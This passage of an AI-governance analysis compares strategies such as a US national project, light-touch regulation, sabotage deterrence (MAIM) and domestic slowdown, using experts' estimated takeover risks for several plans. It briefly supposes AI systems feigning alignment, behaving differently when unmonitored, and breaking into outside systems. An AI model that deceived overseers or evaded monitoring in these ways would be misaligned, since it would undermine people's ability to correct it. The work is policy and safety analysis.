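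Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of September may be close to the most the U.S.-China relationship allows, partly because China is near enough to believe it can catch up. Both predictions are based on current politics, which a serious accident could change. People who work on AI safety still need to know what they could do if Chan and McGuire are right.

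### Three paths without a deal

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (May 2025), by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, describes four ways governments could respond to advanced AI. One is a halt, in which countries would first build an "off switch" (the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere) and then use it. This requires an agreement like the one in the previous section.

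Barnett and Scher describe three paths without an agreement between the United States and China. The US government could run a national project to reach superintelligence first, or it could leave development to private companies under light regulation. Alternatively, states could slow each other down by threatening sabotage. On each path, Barnett and Scher worry about loss of control over AI, misuse by criminals or terrorists, war between great powers, and lasting authoritarian rule.

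The table applies their three paths without a deal to five kinds of work.

| Work | National project | Light-touch private development | Threats of sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | Essential, because one theft could end the lead | Important, but each company decides how much to spend | Still needed against criminals and terrorists |
| Export controls | Essential for keeping China behind | Useful, although American companies still race each other | Risky if they convince China that it is about to lose |
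| Domestic regulation | Mostly idle, since the government runs the project itself | The main public means of restraining careless companies | Useful for showing rivals that nobody is making a bid for dominance |
| Deterrence | Needed to protect the project from attack | Idle until a state sees a company as a threat | The whole strategy depends on it |
| Company safety work | Useful if it moves into the project | Provides most of the protection | Useful for permitted AI, but can't reassure a rival that fears domination |

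Securing model weights has some value on all three paths, so it is a safer choice than most for someone who can't tell which path governments will take. Work on company liability could lose most of its value if the government took over development.

### A national project

In a national project, the US government would bring the leading companies' researchers and chips together under its own control. It would try to reach superintelligence before China, then use its advantage to stop other countries from building dangerous AI.

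Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for this in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the US government to become deeply involved by 2027 or 2028 because AI would be too important to national security to leave to start-ups. He also thought a comfortable lead would give the United States time for safety work that a close race would rule out.

A merger would end the race between American companies. The merged project could then use the whole American lead over China, which was about seven months in June, without falling behind another American developer.

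But the project would have to protect its methods and models from Chinese intelligence, stay ahead, avoid a war, and make its AI trustworthy before its lead ran out. It would then have to control AI development abroad, and somebody would have to prevent the people in charge from seizing power at home. Each of these is difficult, and failing at any one could ruin the plan.

The main danger is that the project runs out of time. Suppose its researchers need two years to make their AI trustworthy but have only seven months before China catches up. They would have to either let China catch up or use an AI that may be working against them. Officials who created the project to beat China would find it hard to choose to wait.

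The project could also create the rival that Washington fears. Even if China had been content to copy American models, it might start its own project or attack the American one once Washington announced a bid for dominance.

This path makes internal governance, spy-proof data centres and quick alignment research more valuable. Voluntary promises between companies would become pointless once the companies had merged, and independent researchers would struggle to help a secret project unless it hired them or used their published work.

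### Light-touch private development

The light-touch path is closest to current American policy. Companies decide what to build, and the government relies on voluntary standards and a few rules.

The White House accord on AI, which six technology companies signed in September, fits this approach. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety by the end of the month. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A new law could not take effect nearly as quickly. But the accord is voluntary, so its value depends on companies keeping promises that may set them back in the race.

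The light-touch path would work only if companies were careful enough without much pressure and defences kept up with misuse. Barnett and Scher are particularly worried about openly released models. Once anyone can download a model that helps people make biological weapons, its developer can't take it back. Some people propose speeding up defensive technology instead of restricting AI, but Barnett and Scher doubt this would be enough, because biological attacks seem much easier to carry out than to stop.

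Governments would also have to stay out of AI development after it became decisive for military power. Barnett and Scher have seen no credible account of how the light-touch path could stay stable for long. They expect it to turn into something else as governments realize what is at stake. The American government's restrictions on Claude, mentioned in the previous section, suggest that this shift has started.

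If they are right, the light-touch path is probably a stage on the way to another path. Someone who works on company safety or domestic rules should ask which parts of that work would still be useful after the change. A tested monitoring system could be useful in a national project or under a treaty, but a promise by one chief executive might not hold in either case.

Without an agreement, the main failure would probably be like the one in the race model, in which companies cut precautions to keep up with each other until one of them loses control of its AI.

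### How deterrence by sabotage is supposed to work

*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) makes the best-known case for threatening sabotage. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

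Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate all the others. If it lost control of the superintelligence, everyone would be in danger. Its rivals have reason to stop it in both cases.
2. They have ways to do so. They could recruit an insider, corrupt a training run, or hack a data centre's power supply. As a last resort, they could bomb it.
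3. An advanced AI project is hard to hide and protect because it needs huge data centres and many staff.
4. Each state therefore expects its rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance, and decides not to make one.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that MAIM already describes the situation between the major AI powers, whether or not they have announced it. They recommend that states make this deterrence more stable. States could tell each other which projects they would treat as threats and how they would escalate. They could also improve their ability to disable such projects by cyberattack, move data centres away from cities, and allow inspections so that ordinary AI services don't provoke an attack.

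The rest of their strategy is to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by guarding chips and model weights, and to make the United States more competitive in areas such as chip manufacturing and drones. They oppose an American project to dominate the world through superintelligence, because China would notice it and could respond with sabotage. They also think a voluntary moratorium would fail because countries couldn't trust each other to keep it.

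### Does it already work, and should states strengthen it?

States have sabotaged rivals' technology before. The Stuxnet computer worm, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. Sabotage can therefore delay a dangerous project, but Iran continued to enrich uranium, so the case isn't evidence that the threat of sabotage makes states give up such projects.

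Events in 2026 provide little support for the factual claim. Trump and Bessent have said openly that the United States must win the AI race or stay ahead in it. China's ministries protested when Washington tightened its chip controls, but neither side publicly threatened to disable the other's AI projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang could reply that deterrence only has to work shortly before a state achieves dominance, and that nobody has come close enough yet. If AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, a state may soon come close enough to test that reply.

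A simple calculation shows why sabotage is a weaker deterrent than nuclear retaliation. Let V be what a state gains if its bid for dominance succeeds, C what it loses if rivals stop it, and q the chance that they do. The bid is worse than doing nothing if

q × C > (1 − q) × V, which simplifies to q > V / (V + C).

In a nuclear war, C includes the destruction of the state's own cities. If C is nine times V, a 10% chance of retaliation is enough to deter. In AI sabotage, C might be only a ruined training run and some damaged buildings. If V is nine times C, rivals need a more than 90% chance of stopping the bid to deter it. These figures are invented, but a state that expects superintelligence to let it rule the world will consider V enormous.

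Rivals therefore have to be very good at stopping such a project, which requires noticing it first. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that noticing it is harder than the proposal assumes. A better algorithm may not show up in satellite pictures or electricity use. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could only give a wide range for how much the company's progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence agency would have to make a similar judgement from stolen documents, and that judgement might determine whether there is a war.

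States may also have little time to respond, perhaps only the two months that the AI Futures Project forecasts between expert-level AI and superintelligence. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of MIRI, who later co-wrote its draft agreement for a halt, argues that the proposal needs clearer thresholds that leave states enough time to act. States that waited for an intelligence explosion to start would act too late if they couldn't confirm it before the AI was able to defend itself. An earlier threshold would give them more time, but it would forbid more of the useful AI that countries want.

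Sabotage may also delay AI development less than its supporters hope. A company can keep copies of its model's weights in several places, so an attack on one data centre would delay the company without destroying the model. After the first attack, the company would probably build better defences, and rivals might then need a more violent attack to cause the same delay.

The worst result would be a war. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation doubt that states could reliably disable a rival's AI development and warn that attempts to do so could escalate. MAIM requires a state to strike first, whereas nuclear deterrence requires it to respond after an attack. Because the decision to strike would depend on what a rival might soon be able to do, a frightened government might attack a harmless project.

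Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that rivals have many ways to watch AI companies, that deterrence doesn't require perfectly sharp thresholds, and that the alternatives are worse. The last point matters because someone who thinks sabotage is dangerous still has to compare it with an unrestricted race, in which states might attack each other anyway, with less warning.

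Some of the recommendations could also backfire much more than others. Clear warnings and remote data centres would make a crisis less deadly, even if deterrence failed. Larger cyberweapons could make both sides more nervous and might spread out of control. An incident channel would be especially valuable without an agreement, because an AI agent that accidentally broke into a foreign data centre could look just like the start of sabotage. A government could therefore reject MAIM as a strategy and still adopt some of its safety measures.

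Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that it was "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over vastly superhuman AI, VOA reports. He wants researchers to leave the default path and develop AI that gives people more autonomy. His view fits one claim in the deterrence argument, that a bid for superintelligence could endanger everyone, including the state making the bid.

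### Is only a halt acceptable?

Barnett and Scher conclude that the national project, the light-touch path and threats of sabotage all carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe, and that only a halt avoids this. They consider the light-touch path extremely unsafe. They think threats of sabotage are likely to be unstable, but want more research because people had only recently begun to analyse this approach.

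Many writers disagree. Aschenbrenner prefers a national project, and Sullivan and Feldman suggest one as an option for World 1, where superintelligence is within reach and China is racing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang prefer deterrence. The AI Futures Project prefers a verified slowdown, which Barnett and Scher's four scenarios don't cover separately. Trump rejects "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle AI and calls the technology "almost completely good".

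Much of this disagreement depends on how hard alignment is. If a few months of intensive work would probably be enough, a national project with a seven-month lead could be a reasonable gamble. If alignment would take decades, that project would fail even if it kept every secret and never provoked a war. People also disagree about whether a halt would last.

The verdict compares how dangerous each path would be if taken. It doesn't make a halt more likely. Someone who fully accepts it may still spend their career on securing model weights or on company safeguards, because these could lower the risk if diplomacy fails. But they shouldn't describe such work as making the remaining risk acceptable.

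### Restraint out of self-interest

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, thinks countries can restrain themselves without first signing a treaty. He argued this in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), a reply to Amodei's proposal for a coalition of democracies.

Tegmark argues that nobody knows how to control AI much more capable than people, so a country that built it would probably lose control, just as it would if its rival built it. He concludes that, to protect Americans, the United States should forbid its companies from building such AI, and that China should do the same to protect its government and people. Both could still develop what he calls tool AI, meaning controllable systems that help with particular jobs. Once they had rules at home, they could press other countries to adopt similar ones.

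Governments already regulate many dangerous products, such as untested medicines, without a treaty. China has required companies to register public generative AI services since 2023, mainly for domestic reasons. Such rules show that a government will restrict its AI industry when it sees a danger to itself, although censoring a chatbot is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up superintelligence.

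According to the race argument, restraint is foolish because the other side will go ahead. The following example uses invented numbers to test Tegmark's reply. Suppose a government values superintelligence under its own control at 1, no superintelligence at 0.6, superintelligence under its rival's control at 0.2, and AI takeover at 0. Suppose also that if both countries build, each is equally likely to finish first. The table shows the value the government can expect from holding back or building, depending on the chance that the winner loses control.

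| Chance of takeover | What the rival does | Value of holding back | Value of building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Holds back | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 20% | Builds | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| 80% | Holds back | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 80% | Builds | 0.04 | 0.12 |

In this example, if the chance of takeover is 20%, a government does better to build whatever its rival does, so the race argument is correct. If the chance is 80%, the government does better to hold back as long as its rival does too. This supports Tegmark, since neither country could gain by breaking an informal understanding. Holding back becomes the better response to a rival that holds back once the chance of takeover passes 40%.

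If its rival is going to build anyway, a government still does slightly better by building too, because it faces most of the danger either way and might win. Restraint therefore requires each government to believe in the danger and to believe that the other does too. A treaty with inspections could convince each government of the second point. Without one, a government would have to rely on its rival's domestic laws, what the rival's leaders say, and what its own spies can find out.

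The example leaves out that a rushed race may make takeover more likely. Suppose the chance of takeover is 80% if only the rival builds but 95% if both hurry. Then holding back is worth 0.04 and building only 0.03. This would be a very strong argument for a government to hold back even while its rival builds, but it depends on competition adding a lot of danger and on the rival slowing down when nobody is chasing it.

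Current leaders don't seem to share Tegmark's view of the risk, which is the main difficulty for his argument. Xi has called for AI to remain under human control, but China continues to build more capable systems. Trump expects the AI race to have a winner. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, but the administration's position is far from hers. For now, Tegmark's argument is more useful as a reason to persuade governments of the danger than as a prediction that they will hold back.

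Even without an agreement, each government has its own reason to keep people involved in military AI decisions, because no president wants a machine to start a war without permission. In a crisis, however, self-interest could also lead governments to reduce human involvement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. Without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

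### Regulating at home first

In July 2026, Kokotajlo proposed that the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. This plan relies less on China reaching the same conclusion independently. He guesses that a rule reserving 80% of companies' computing power for customers would slow American progress by 25 to 50%.

The obvious objection is that China could ignore the invitation and catch up. Suppose that the United States is seven months ahead, both countries would otherwise move at the same speed, and only the United States slows down. China draws level after

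lead ÷ fraction by which the United States slows down.

| American slowdown | Time until China draws level | Extra time for safety work by then | Lead left after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 28 months | 7 months | 4 months |
| 50% | 14 months | 7 months | 1 month |
| Full stop | 7 months | 7 months | None |

In every case, the United States gains exactly seven months before it loses its lead. At half speed, for example, it takes 14 months to make seven months of ordinary progress. A milder law doesn't create more time for safety work, but it gives the two governments longer to negotiate. If making AI safe takes years, domestic regulation therefore can't replace an agreement, but the United States can make one more likely by using up its lead this way.

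A one-year trial of the milder law may be worthwhile. It would shorten the US lead by three months, while a matching Chinese law could give both countries much more time. Congress could set the limits to expire unless China adopted comparable ones, which would also give China less reason to wait and catch up. But Chinese leaders might see a short deadline as an ultimatum.

The lead might also shrink more slowly than the table suggests, because Chinese companies would have fewer new American models to copy. But if American secrecy is poor, China could gain more from theft than it loses from slower releases, and the seven-month lead could disappear much sooner.

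Bessent makes a different version of the race argument. He says that AI-based cyberattacks come from Chinese models and that the best defence is for American companies to stay at the frontier, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But models from OpenAI and Anthropic also broke into real organisations this year, so staying ahead creates some of the danger he wants to defend against. His objection is weaker against Kokotajlo's rule than against a halt, because under the rule companies could still use 80% of their computing power to run their best models for customers, including the people who defend hospitals and power stations.

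China also couldn't easily tell whether American companies were obeying the law, though it might learn something from court cases, whistleblowers and the press. The United States would have fewer such sources in China, so a matching Chinese law might reassure the United States less than the American law reassured China. Both sides would probably want inspections before slowing down by much more.

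The United States could begin with rules that would barely reduce its lead. For example, Triolo's incident channel would require each government to make its companies report serious incidents. The United States could adopt such a law without waiting for China, and its companies are already promising to monitor whether their models access outside systems in unexpected ways. If China then refused to require similar reports, Washington would have some evidence about China's interest in a larger deal, with little burden on American developers.

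## How far estimates of risk move from one scenario to another

The choice between making a safer scenario more likely and making the expected one less dangerous depends on how likely and how dangerous each scenario is.

In October 2025, Greenblatt put the risk of takeover at 7% in his Plan A, about 45% in Plan D and 75% in Plan E. By mid-2026 he had raised his estimate for Plan A to about 19%, because the 7% applied only to a nearly ideal version of the plan, and he still put Plan D at about 45%. Moving from Plan D to Plan A would cut the risk by 84% on the earlier figures and by 58% on the later ones.

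### Lifland's figures for five plans

Lifland compared more plans in a supplement to *AI 2040*. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) gives Lifland's estimates, which assume that someone attempts each plan from early 2029. The last column shows the range of odds that five of the scenario's six authors gave for each plan.

| Plan | Time from automated coder to AI that could take over | Risk of takeover | Chance of a great future | Odds that the plan happens |
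|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | 6 years | 28% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China and use the longer lead | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 1.5 years | 55% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company spends some of its lead | 1.1 years | 60% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | 1 year | 75% | 10% | 25–50% |

Plan C in this table has no domestic regulation, so it is close to Greenblatt's original Plan C. Plan D still puts at least 1% of resources into safety. Lifland counts anything below that as an even worse Plan E.

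Lifland expects about 200 researcher-years of safety work under Plan D and a million under Plan A, which is 5,000 times as much, but his estimate of the risk falls by less than two-thirds. He must think either that extra work soon becomes much less useful or that much of the danger has little to do with the amount of research. For example, regulators could approve a dangerous system by mistake.

Extra time doesn't explain all of the difference either. Plan C lasts only about five weeks longer than Plan D, but its risk is 15 points lower. A company willing to pause at all is probably more careful in other ways.

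The plans also differ in what happens if people avoid a takeover. Under Plan A, people avoid a takeover in 72 cases out of 100, and a great future follows in 42 of those 72, or 58%. Under Plan D, they avoid one in 25 cases out of 100, and a great future follows in 10 of those 25, or 40%. Anyone who counts only takeover risk will therefore underrate Plan A.

These estimates are conditional, which readers easily overlook. Hamamoto first described the 42% as the team's estimated chance of success and later corrected this. The chance that Plan A happens and leads to a great future is 42% of 3 to 15%, or about 1 to 6%.

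### The overall risk

Multiplying each plan's probability by its risk and adding up the results gives the overall risk of takeover. The authors' odds are ranges, so one has to choose a probability within each. Suppose that Plans A and B each have a 10% chance, C+ and C each have 20%, and D has 40%. With Lifland's risks, the total is

0.10 × 28 + 0.10 × 50 + 0.20 × 55 + 0.20 × 60 + 0.40 × 75 = 60.8%.

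Plan D contributes 30 points of this, or almost half. The sum leaves out a shutdown, Plan E and anything nobody has thought of.

Changing the five probabilities has little effect on the total, which stays between 56% and 65% as long as the probabilities add up to 100% and stay within the authors' ranges. Changing the risk of a single plan matters more. Greenblatt gives Plan D a 45% risk of takeover and Kokotajlo gives it 90%. Replacing Lifland's 75% with their figures, and leaving everything else unchanged, gives totals of 49% and 67% respectively.

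Two people can agree on how likely each plan is and still differ by 18 points in their estimates of risk, because they disagree about how dangerous a race would be.

### Two ways to lower the risk

Imagine a project that persuades a company's leaders to take safety more seriously and so shifts some probability from Plan D to Plan C. If it shifts a share s, it lowers the overall risk by

s × (r_D − r_C).

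A different project develops safeguards that a small team could use even in a company that is racing. If it lowers the risk within Plan D by an amount k, it lowers the overall risk by

p_D × k.

The projects do equal good when

k = s × (r_D − r_C) / p_D.

The table applies this to three of the authors, for a project that shifts one percentage point of probability.

| | Greenblatt | Lifland | Kokotajlo |
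|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of Plan D | 28% | 25% | 30% |
| Risk under Plan D | 45% | 75% | 90% |
| Risk under Plan C | 20% | 60% | 70% |
| Overall risk removed by the shift, in points | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Equally good cut in the risk within Plan D, in points | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

On Greenblatt's figures, the safeguards would have to cut the risk under Plan D from 45% to 44.1% to match the shift. That is a reduction of one fiftieth, and on the other two sets of figures the reduction needed is less than one hundredth. Safeguards that cut the Plan D risk by 5 percentage points would, on Greenblatt's figures, be worth as much as moving 5.6 percentage points of probability to Plan C.

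The estimates for Plan C aren't quite comparable. Greenblatt's and Kokotajlo's are for the Plan C story in *AI 2040*, while Lifland's 60% comes from his comparison of the plans. His estimate for the story was about 50%. If we used that instead, the shift would remove 0.25 points and the break-even cut would be one point.

The break-even point also depends on how likely a race is. Thomas Larsen, lead author of *AI 2040*, gives Plan D a 50% chance. With Greenblatt's risks and Larsen's odds, the safeguards would have to reduce risk by only half a percentage point to break even. Someone who thinks a race is unlikely should favor the alternative, because safeguards for Plan D do nothing if it doesn't happen.

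### Why Greenblatt favours Plans C and D

Greenblatt concluded in 2025 that most effort should go into Plans C and D, even though Plan A is much safer. He stressed the role of AI companies' leaders and staff.

Removing all of the risk under a plan would reduce total risk by p × r, the probability of that plan's scenario multiplied by the risk within it. For Plan D, on Greenblatt's 2026 figures, that is 28% of 45%, or 12.6 percentage points. For Plan A, it is at most 2.9 points, even using the highest probability any author gave it. A safety team that prepares only for a world with a treaty, as in Plan A, is therefore addressing a small part of the total risk.

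Plan C also depends on fewer people. A chief executive can decide to use a company's lead for safety work, but Plan A requires two governments that distrust each other to cooperate.

This reasoning applies to work that makes Plan A safer once it exists, not to work that makes Plan A more likely. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A removes 0.38 points of risk on Greenblatt's 2025 figures and 0.26 on his later ones. On Lifland's figures it removes 0.47 points, about three times as much as moving the same point to Plan C. Someone who trusts Lifland's figures should therefore prefer to campaign for a treaty, unless adding a point to Plan A's probability is more than three times as hard as adding one to Plan C's.

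On Greenblatt's 2026 figures, moving one percentage point of probability to Plan A reduces risk by 0.26 points, barely more than the 0.25 points from moving it to Plan C. This closeness probably means little, because he gave his risk estimates of 19% for Plan A and 20% for Plan C in response to differently worded questions.

### The same figures as a case for campaigning

In a forum essay from the summer of 2026, the head of a think tank that talks to policymakers about AI risk uses Greenblatt's numbers to argue for more advocacy, and admits to having a stake in the conclusion. The essayist reasons that if the risk falls from 45% under Plan D to 7% under Plan A, and the plans differ mostly in political will, then a lack of will is the main obstacle to reducing the risk. The essayist objects that the plans treat political will as fixed when people could be working to change it.

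Part of the evidence is that companies don't use some of the safety measures already available. In one rating of their practices, the best company scored 35%, while a company that copied the best practices in the industry would have scored 59%. New research can't close that gap unless companies adopt it, though even a score of 59% leaves much for research to improve.

There are also few advocates. The essayist counts about 3.6 researchers for every advocate in American AI governance and would like at least as many advocates as researchers. The advocates would try to persuade the 100 to 1,000 people whose beliefs determine how much a government will do. In the essayist's experience, many of these people have never had a serious conversation about losing control of AI.

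Suppose technical work could cut the risk under Plan D by 10 percentage points. On Greenblatt's odds, that would lower the overall risk by 2.8 points. To match it, campaigners would have to move about 7 points of probability from Plan D to Plan A on his 2025 figures, or 11 points on his 2026 figures. That is a lot to ask of any campaign, since none of the authors gives Plan A more than a 15% chance.

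The essay gives evidence both for and against the idea that persuasion can do this. By its count, 40 members of Congress have publicly discussed artificial general intelligence or loss of control, and the number has doubled about every five and a half months. If that continued, half of Congress would have done so by about October 2027. That could still be too late if AI automates AI research in 2027, and talking about a danger is much easier than voting for a treaty. The essay also cites research in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, one of the best methods known, moved people's attitudes by only 0.08 standard deviations.

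Some people worry that early campaigning will lock in bad rules. The essayist replies that bad rules matter less than AI takeover if the risk of takeover is around 50%. This reply is convincing if we accept Kokotajlo's or Lifland's estimates of the risk in a race, but it would be weak if the risk were 2%, because a clumsy law could then easily do more harm than it prevented.

Greenblatt and the essayist could accept the same table and still give different advice, because the table doesn't show how much effort it takes to change a probability by one percentage point. An engineer at an AI company can probably reduce the risk within Plan D more easily than a former diplomat can, but the diplomat may find it easier to make a safer scenario more likely.

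### How much weight the figures can bear

All of these numbers are personal judgements. They can't be checked against a record, because nobody has seen a superintelligence project run under any of the plans. Lifland is "very much not confident" in his precise estimates, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D.

The *AI 2040* authors spent months on the same scenarios and still disagree widely about some of them.

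| Plan | Lowest risk given by an author | Highest risk given by an author |
|---|---|---|
| A | 19% | 30% |
| C, as told in the scenario | about 20% | about 70% |
| D | 45% | 90% |

Estimates of risk under Plan D differ by 45 points, nearly as much as the 47 points between Lifland's own estimates for Plan A and Plan D. For Plan D, the choice of forecaster therefore matters about as much as the choice of scenario.

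The highest risk estimate for Plan A is well below the lowest for Plan D, so the differences between the authors' estimates don't change which plan ranks as safer. But all the authors who gave estimates helped write Plan A, which the AI Futures Project calls "the least bad plan we currently know of". A sceptic about treaties might have put its risk much higher.

Estimates also depend on how the plan and the disaster are described. Kokotajlo's figure of roughly 15% for total catastrophe under a plan like Plan A is below the whole range given for Plan A itself. He may have had a better version of the plan in mind, or a narrower kind of disaster.

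Lifland's estimates also assume that a plan begins in early 2029. If AI automates AI research in 2027, as he now thinks likely, a treaty signed in 2029 would come after the progress it was meant to slow, and the 28% estimate for Plan A would no longer apply.

### If alignment is easier or harder than expected

As with the choice between a national project and a halt, much of the disagreement about Plan D probably comes from different views of how hard alignment is. A single figure such as 45% averages over the easy and the hard cases.

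An analysis from late 2024 separates them. It compares three broad strategies:

- In cooperative development, governments use regulation and international rules to keep trustworthy developers ahead, and those developers use their AI to build defences that spread through society. Several developers remain, so no single failure is fatal.
- In strategic advantage, the United States or a group of allies runs a national project of the kind described in the previous section.
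- In a global moratorium, countries stop or greatly slow development above a certain level of capability.

The analysts judge each strategy by the time until AI can fully replace a remote worker in any economically or scientifically important job, and by how difficult alignment is. That difficulty runs from "easy", where current methods work even for superintelligence, to "impossible", where any system trained by deep learning starts to seek power once it is capable enough. The table shows which strategies they prefer.

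| Alignment | Less than 5 years left | 5 to 20 years left | More than 20 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Strategic advantage | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
| Moderate | Strategic advantage or a moratorium | Cooperative development with much stronger oversight, or strategic advantage | Cooperative development |
| Very hard | Moratorium | Moratorium, at least for the first ten years or so | Cooperative development |

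In the first column, the advice changes from racing to stopping as alignment gets harder, with everything else held fixed. No change in the timeline, the lead or the prospects for a treaty reverses the advice more completely. If alignment is easy, the main dangers on a short timeline are misuse and hostile rivals, and a strong central project can deal with both. The analysts call the same project part of a "suicide race" if alignment is very hard.

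The difficulty makes no difference in the last column. With more than twenty years, researchers may find a safer way to build AI, and a moratorium now would use up political support long before anyone needed it. Racing early would also be a mistake because it would start an arms race and bring the danger closer.

The analysts make an exception for extremely short timelines, giving 2027 as an example. In that case they lean towards a moratorium even if alignment is fairly easy, because society would have had no time to prepare for misuse or conflict between states. This exception matters to anyone who accepts the latest forecast from Lifland and his colleagues.

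The table ranks the strategies by desirability, assuming that each could work. The analysts think cooperative development is the easiest to bring about and a moratorium the hardest. They also warn that a failed moratorium might be worse than none, since it could slow only the most careful developers. Using the table to choose a strategy therefore requires weighting each one's desirability by its chance of success, as with Plans A to D.

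### When nobody knows how hard alignment is

Someone choosing a strategy today doesn't know which row of that table applies. Researchers can count chips and compare test scores, but they have no agreed way to measure how hard it will be to align a system that doesn't exist yet. In the moderate cases, the evidence may mislead them because an AI could pretend to be aligned.

An invented example shows what this does to the choice. Suppose that, on a short timeline, a national project succeeds 70% of the time if alignment is easy and 5% of the time if it is very hard. Attempting a moratorium succeeds 40% of the time in both cases, and mostly fails because countries don't keep to it. If h is the chance that alignment is very hard, the two are equally good when

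0.70 × (1 − h) + 0.05 × h = 0.40,

which gives h = 46%. A person who puts h at 30% should back the national project, and a person who puts it at 60% should back the moratorium. Neither has to be sure that alignment is easy or hard, and they may agree about everything to do with China.

It also helps to choose a strategy that can be changed later. This is partly why the analysts prefer cooperative development as a default. Governments can gradually tighten its rules into a moratorium, or take over the companies if cooperation fails. A national project is much harder to reverse, because rivals will have started their own. A moratorium is in between, because countries could lift it gradually, but progress might then be very fast if chips had kept improving in the meantime.

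This flexibility is less useful when time is short. A government that waits two years to learn how hard alignment is may find out only after someone has built the system it hoped to prevent. Research that measures the difficulty early, for example by testing whether models behave differently when there are no signs of monitoring, is therefore useful to people on every side of the argument.

### Which verdicts change

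The following table starts from a world where AI automates AI research within about three years, the leading developer is a few months ahead, no international agreement is expected and alignment is fairly easy. Each of the last four columns changes one of these assumptions. "Reverses" means that a good choice becomes a poor one, or the other way round. "Weakens" means that the verdict stays the same but the reasons for it are weaker. The entries are rough judgements about where one more person or grant would help.

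Racing is rated as good in the starting scenario only because alignment is assumed to be fairly easy. Training students remains a poor choice when alignment is very hard, because even though more researchers are needed, the students would still finish too late. Protecting model weights is the only strategy whose rating is the same in every scenario.

| Strategy | Verdict at the start | Decades remain | One developer is years ahead | An agreement is in force | Alignment is very hard |
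|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights | Good | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Cheap safeguards inside the leading company | Good | Weakens | Holds | Weakens | Weakens |
| Safeguards at trailing developers | Good | Holds | Reverses | Holds | Weakens |
| Racing to extend a national lead | Good | Reverses | Weakens | Reverses | Reverses |
| Training students | Poor | Reverses | Weakens | Reverses | Holds |
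| Slow, basic alignment research | Poor | Reverses | Weakens | Reverses | Weakens |
| Verification technology | Poor | Weakens | Holds | Reverses | Weakens |

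## How writers justify the scenario they plan for

Protecting model weights is the only strategy in the previous section's last table whose rating never changes. People doing almost any other kind of safety work have to decide which future to prepare for. Writers defend that decision with several arguments, and an argument that suits a single researcher may be a poor guide for a funder or a government.

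### What will probably happen

The simplest reason to plan for a scenario is that it is the most likely one. A 2026 forum post on safety strategy uses this argument against plans that need an idealised government. If AGI is only about four years away, according to the post, Trump will probably still be in power in the United States and Xi in China, trust between countries will probably be low, and the first AGI will probably come from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

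Knowing who will be in charge can reveal obstacles that an abstract plan misses. Trump is 80 and Xi is 73, so advanced AI may be their best chance of getting medicine that extends their lives. One writer suggests that a long pause could therefore be fatal to the two people who would have to agree to it. This is speculation about their motives, but anyone planning for a treaty has to explain why these leaders would sign it.

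The most likely scenario may still be less likely than all the others combined. *AI 2040* puts the chance of a race at 25 to 50%, so someone who prepares only for a race ignores outcomes with a combined chance of at least 50%. Adding details to a scenario makes it less likely. The forum post lists five open questions, including whether China invades Taiwan and whether the United States and Europe remain allies. If the most likely answer to each had an 80% chance and the answers were independent, the chance of all five being right would be about a third.

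Even professional forecasters don't always write about the future they consider most likely. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the timeline in *AI 2040*, where superintelligence arrives by default in 2030, is rather long in his view. That year is the median forecast of his co-author Thomas Larsen, and the group wanted its scenarios to cover different years because it is uncertain when superintelligence will arrive.

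### Where effort changes most

Someone can also choose a scenario because their work would make a big difference there. Forethought compares timelines by this kind of leverage. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thinks about this in terms of odds, meaning the chance of survival divided by the chance of disaster. He says he worked hardest when he thought humanity's chance of survival was around 50%, because an improvement in the odds changes the probability most at that point.

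If the chance of avoiding a takeover is p, doubling the odds raises it to 2p / (1 + p). The table shows the result for several of the risk estimates from the previous section and for an invented estimate of 99%.

| Estimate | Risk of takeover | Risk after the odds double | Reduction, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, Plan A (2025) | 7% | 3.6% | 3.4 |
| Lifland, Plan A | 28% | 16.3% | 11.7 |
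| Greenblatt, Plan D | 45% | 29.0% | 16.0 |
| Lifland, Plan D | 75% | 60.0% | 15.0 |
| Kokotajlo, Plan D | 90% | 81.8% | 8.2 |
| Invented | 99% | 98.0% | 1.0 |

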